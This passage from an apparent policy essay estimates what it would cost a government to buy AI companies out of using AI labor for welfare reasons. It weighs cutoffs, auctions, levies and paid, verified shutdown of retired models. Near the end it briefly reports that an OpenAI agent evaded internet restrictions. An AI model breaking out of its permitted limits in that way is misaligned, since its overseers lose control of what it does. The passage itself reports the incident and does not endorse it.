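| One class of use, Anthropic's current models | 5% of sales | $1.2 billion |
| Same class, permanently | 5% of valuation | $70 billion |
| All of Anthropic's current models | successors released on schedule | $23 billion |
| Welfare limits at Anthropic | 10% more computing to serve customers | $1 billion a year |
| A kind of system, OpenAI and Anthropic | a = 50%, b = 10% | $130 billion |
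| Both companies outright | full valuation | $2.65 trillion |

Valuations are also unstable. In late October, some investors cut their estimate of Anthropic's value from about $2 trillion to $1.5 trillion within a week. A government that had agreed on a price at the start of that week would have overpaid by up to $500 billion.

The United States produces about $31 trillion a year, so a payment on the British scale of one-twentieth of national product would be about $1.55 trillion. That would cover 58 percent of the two companies' combined valuation and leave nothing for Google, Meta or xAI. Washington Examiner's *Don't fall for Bernie Sanders's authoritarian AI power grab*, an opinion piece, put half the equity of the top seven AI companies at about $2.5 trillion in June, which implies about $5 trillion for all their equity. Mint's *Anthropic's IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*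 gives world product as $118 trillion, and one-twentieth of that, $5.9 trillion, would be enough to buy all seven. But the British ratio shows only what one parliament agreed to pay.

Compensating creditors would add to the cost of a buyout. According to Mint, Anthropic has promised $900.9 billion in long-term purchases and leases, mostly for computing. If the company closed and the owners of the data centers could rent them out again at 70 percent of the agreed price, they would lose about $270 billion, on top of investors' losses. *After the AI Crash* (2026) proposes that Congress turn data centers stranded by a crash into a public cloud. A government could do the same with computing capacity it had bought out.

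### Where the history transfers badly

Britain's commissioners worked from a registry that listed every enslaved person. AI companies can start thousands of new copies of a model almost at once, so a payment per copy would reward them for running more. Basing payments on revenue or computing use from before the buyout was announced would be safer. Even then, it would be unclear how many beings the buyout protects. Bostrom and Shulman think that running the same program twice produces twice as much conscious experience, but nobody can test this.

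AI work can also move much faster than a plantation could. Many of Anthropic's customers have no long-term contract, and 48 percent of its revenue comes through the cloud marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, where customers can find other models. If four-fifths of the work moved to other providers, the $23 billion would end only a fifth of it, which works out to $115 billion for all of it. Openly released models would be even harder to buy out, because anyone with a copy and enough computing power can run one, and no seller can promise to withdraw every copy. Jacobin's *Bernie and AOC Pump the Brakes on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez have proposed pausing construction of new data centers and banning exports of AI chips to countries that do not regulate AI enough. They are concerned about lost jobs and other harms to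 people, but a buyout would need similar limits on chips to keep the work from moving abroad.

AI models become obsolete so quickly that a slow buyout would pay for assets with almost no remaining value. Britain took two years after passing its Act to pay most owners. On the assumptions above, the models Anthropic sells today would earn nothing after one year. Their fair price falls every month, so a company that negotiated for a year and still received the original sum would collect a windfall.

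The hardest problem is that an AI system cannot testify reliably about its own interests. Frederick Douglass could tell audiences what slavery had done to him, but a company can train a model to express contentment, distress or uncertainty. If the government paid only for models that seemed to suffer, companies that wanted to sell would have a reason to train models to complain, and if distress triggered costly welfare rules, companies would have a reason to train it away. Inspectors would therefore have to rely on a system's structure and training, although companies might learn to disguise those too.

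### Comparing the designs

A government could announce now that it will never compensate anyone for AI systems built after today. It could do this without deciding whether current systems are sentient, and it could reduce the claim for a class of use from $70 billion to $1.2 billion. The cutoff would have to be the day of the announcement, or companies would rush to build systems before it. Companies may not believe the announcement and may expect a later government to pay anyway, as fishing boat owners do. Even then, the cutoff would give courts and legislators a reason to reject later claims.

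**Falling-price auctions.** The government could invite companies to bid for payments to stop using AI labor, and lower the maximum price in each round. This worked in Germany's coal auctions when there were enough bidders, but only a few companies build the most advanced AI models, and they might all wait or bid close to the maximum. The lowest bids would come from companies whose models were about to become obsolete. An auction would suit the many more businesses that run AI systems for a particular use, such as companion chatbots, if the maximum price fell monthly instead of yearly.

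**An industry levy.** American cigarette makers paid for the tobacco buyout, and AI companies could pay for this one. OpenAI's revenue is about $50 billion a year and Anthropic's is about $68 billion at its third-quarter pace, although they calculate revenue differently. A levy of 1 percent on both would raise about $1.2 billion a year, enough to end the class of use in the example within a year. The rate could rise with the number of markers of moral status in a company's systems, which would also discourage companies from building systems with those markers. A levy would spare taxpayers who never used AI, though companies would pass some of the cost on to customers. The fund would also depend on the industry's continued growth.

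**Payment for verified shutdown.** The government could pay in installments and stop if inspectors found a retired model running. Suppose a company could earn $2 billion a year by secretly running the model, and inspectors had a 25 percent chance of catching it. Cheating would be unprofitable only if the company stood to lose more than $8 billion in unpaid installments. Requiring the company to destroy the weights, as the government scrapped fishing boats, would not be enough, because the company could hide a copy without leaving a trace. Destruction might also harm a system that has an interest in surviving. If an independent custodian held the weights instead, the system could still be compensated later, an option Bostrom and Shulman raise. They also suggest that an AI inspector could examine private computers, report violations, then discard its memory of everything else.

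**No payment.** The government could ban the practice without paying, which avoids rewarding companies for something that may be wrong. It also avoids endorsing their claim to own AI labor, although a government that did pay could partly avoid this by treating the payment as a ransom. Paying could also establish a rule that governments must buy AI systems out of forced labor, which would be hard to reverse. Forethought's *Project Ideas* lists shaping norms among the main benefits of early work on digital minds. But companies would fight an unpaid ban or try to move, and they have little reason to fear one at present. Under the inequality used earlier for slave owners, a company that saw a 5 percent chance of an unpaid ban and a 90 percent chance of receiving a promised payment would demand about 106 percent of what the practice was worth to it. If it saw a 50 percent chance of an unpaid ban,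 it would accept about 56 percent.

Companies already give up revenue without compensation when they have their own reasons to. Anthropic estimates that customers who violated its policies supplied 5 to 7 percent of its revenue between January and September 2026, which would be roughly $2 billion. Grandhi reports that Anthropic cut them off in August. Mint suggests that they included rival AI developers training their models on Claude's answers, which would have given Anthropic a commercial reason to drop them.

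OpenAI also slowed down for safety reasons in 2026. Axios reported that it stopped part of its training for two weeks in August. In September it paused training of its most capable models after one of its agents evaded internet restrictions, and Reuters reported that it had shelved the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra. There is no sign that anyone paid OpenAI to make these decisions. They were temporary and meant to protect people from AI systems, so they are weak evidence of whether a company would permanently give up a profitable use of an AI system for that system's sake.

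Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, interprets Anthropic's prospectus to mean that the company will not slow AI development unless the rest of the industry does too. A company that stops alone loses customers to its rivals, but a rule that binds every company removes that part of the loss. The government would then need to pay less compensation, and possibly none.
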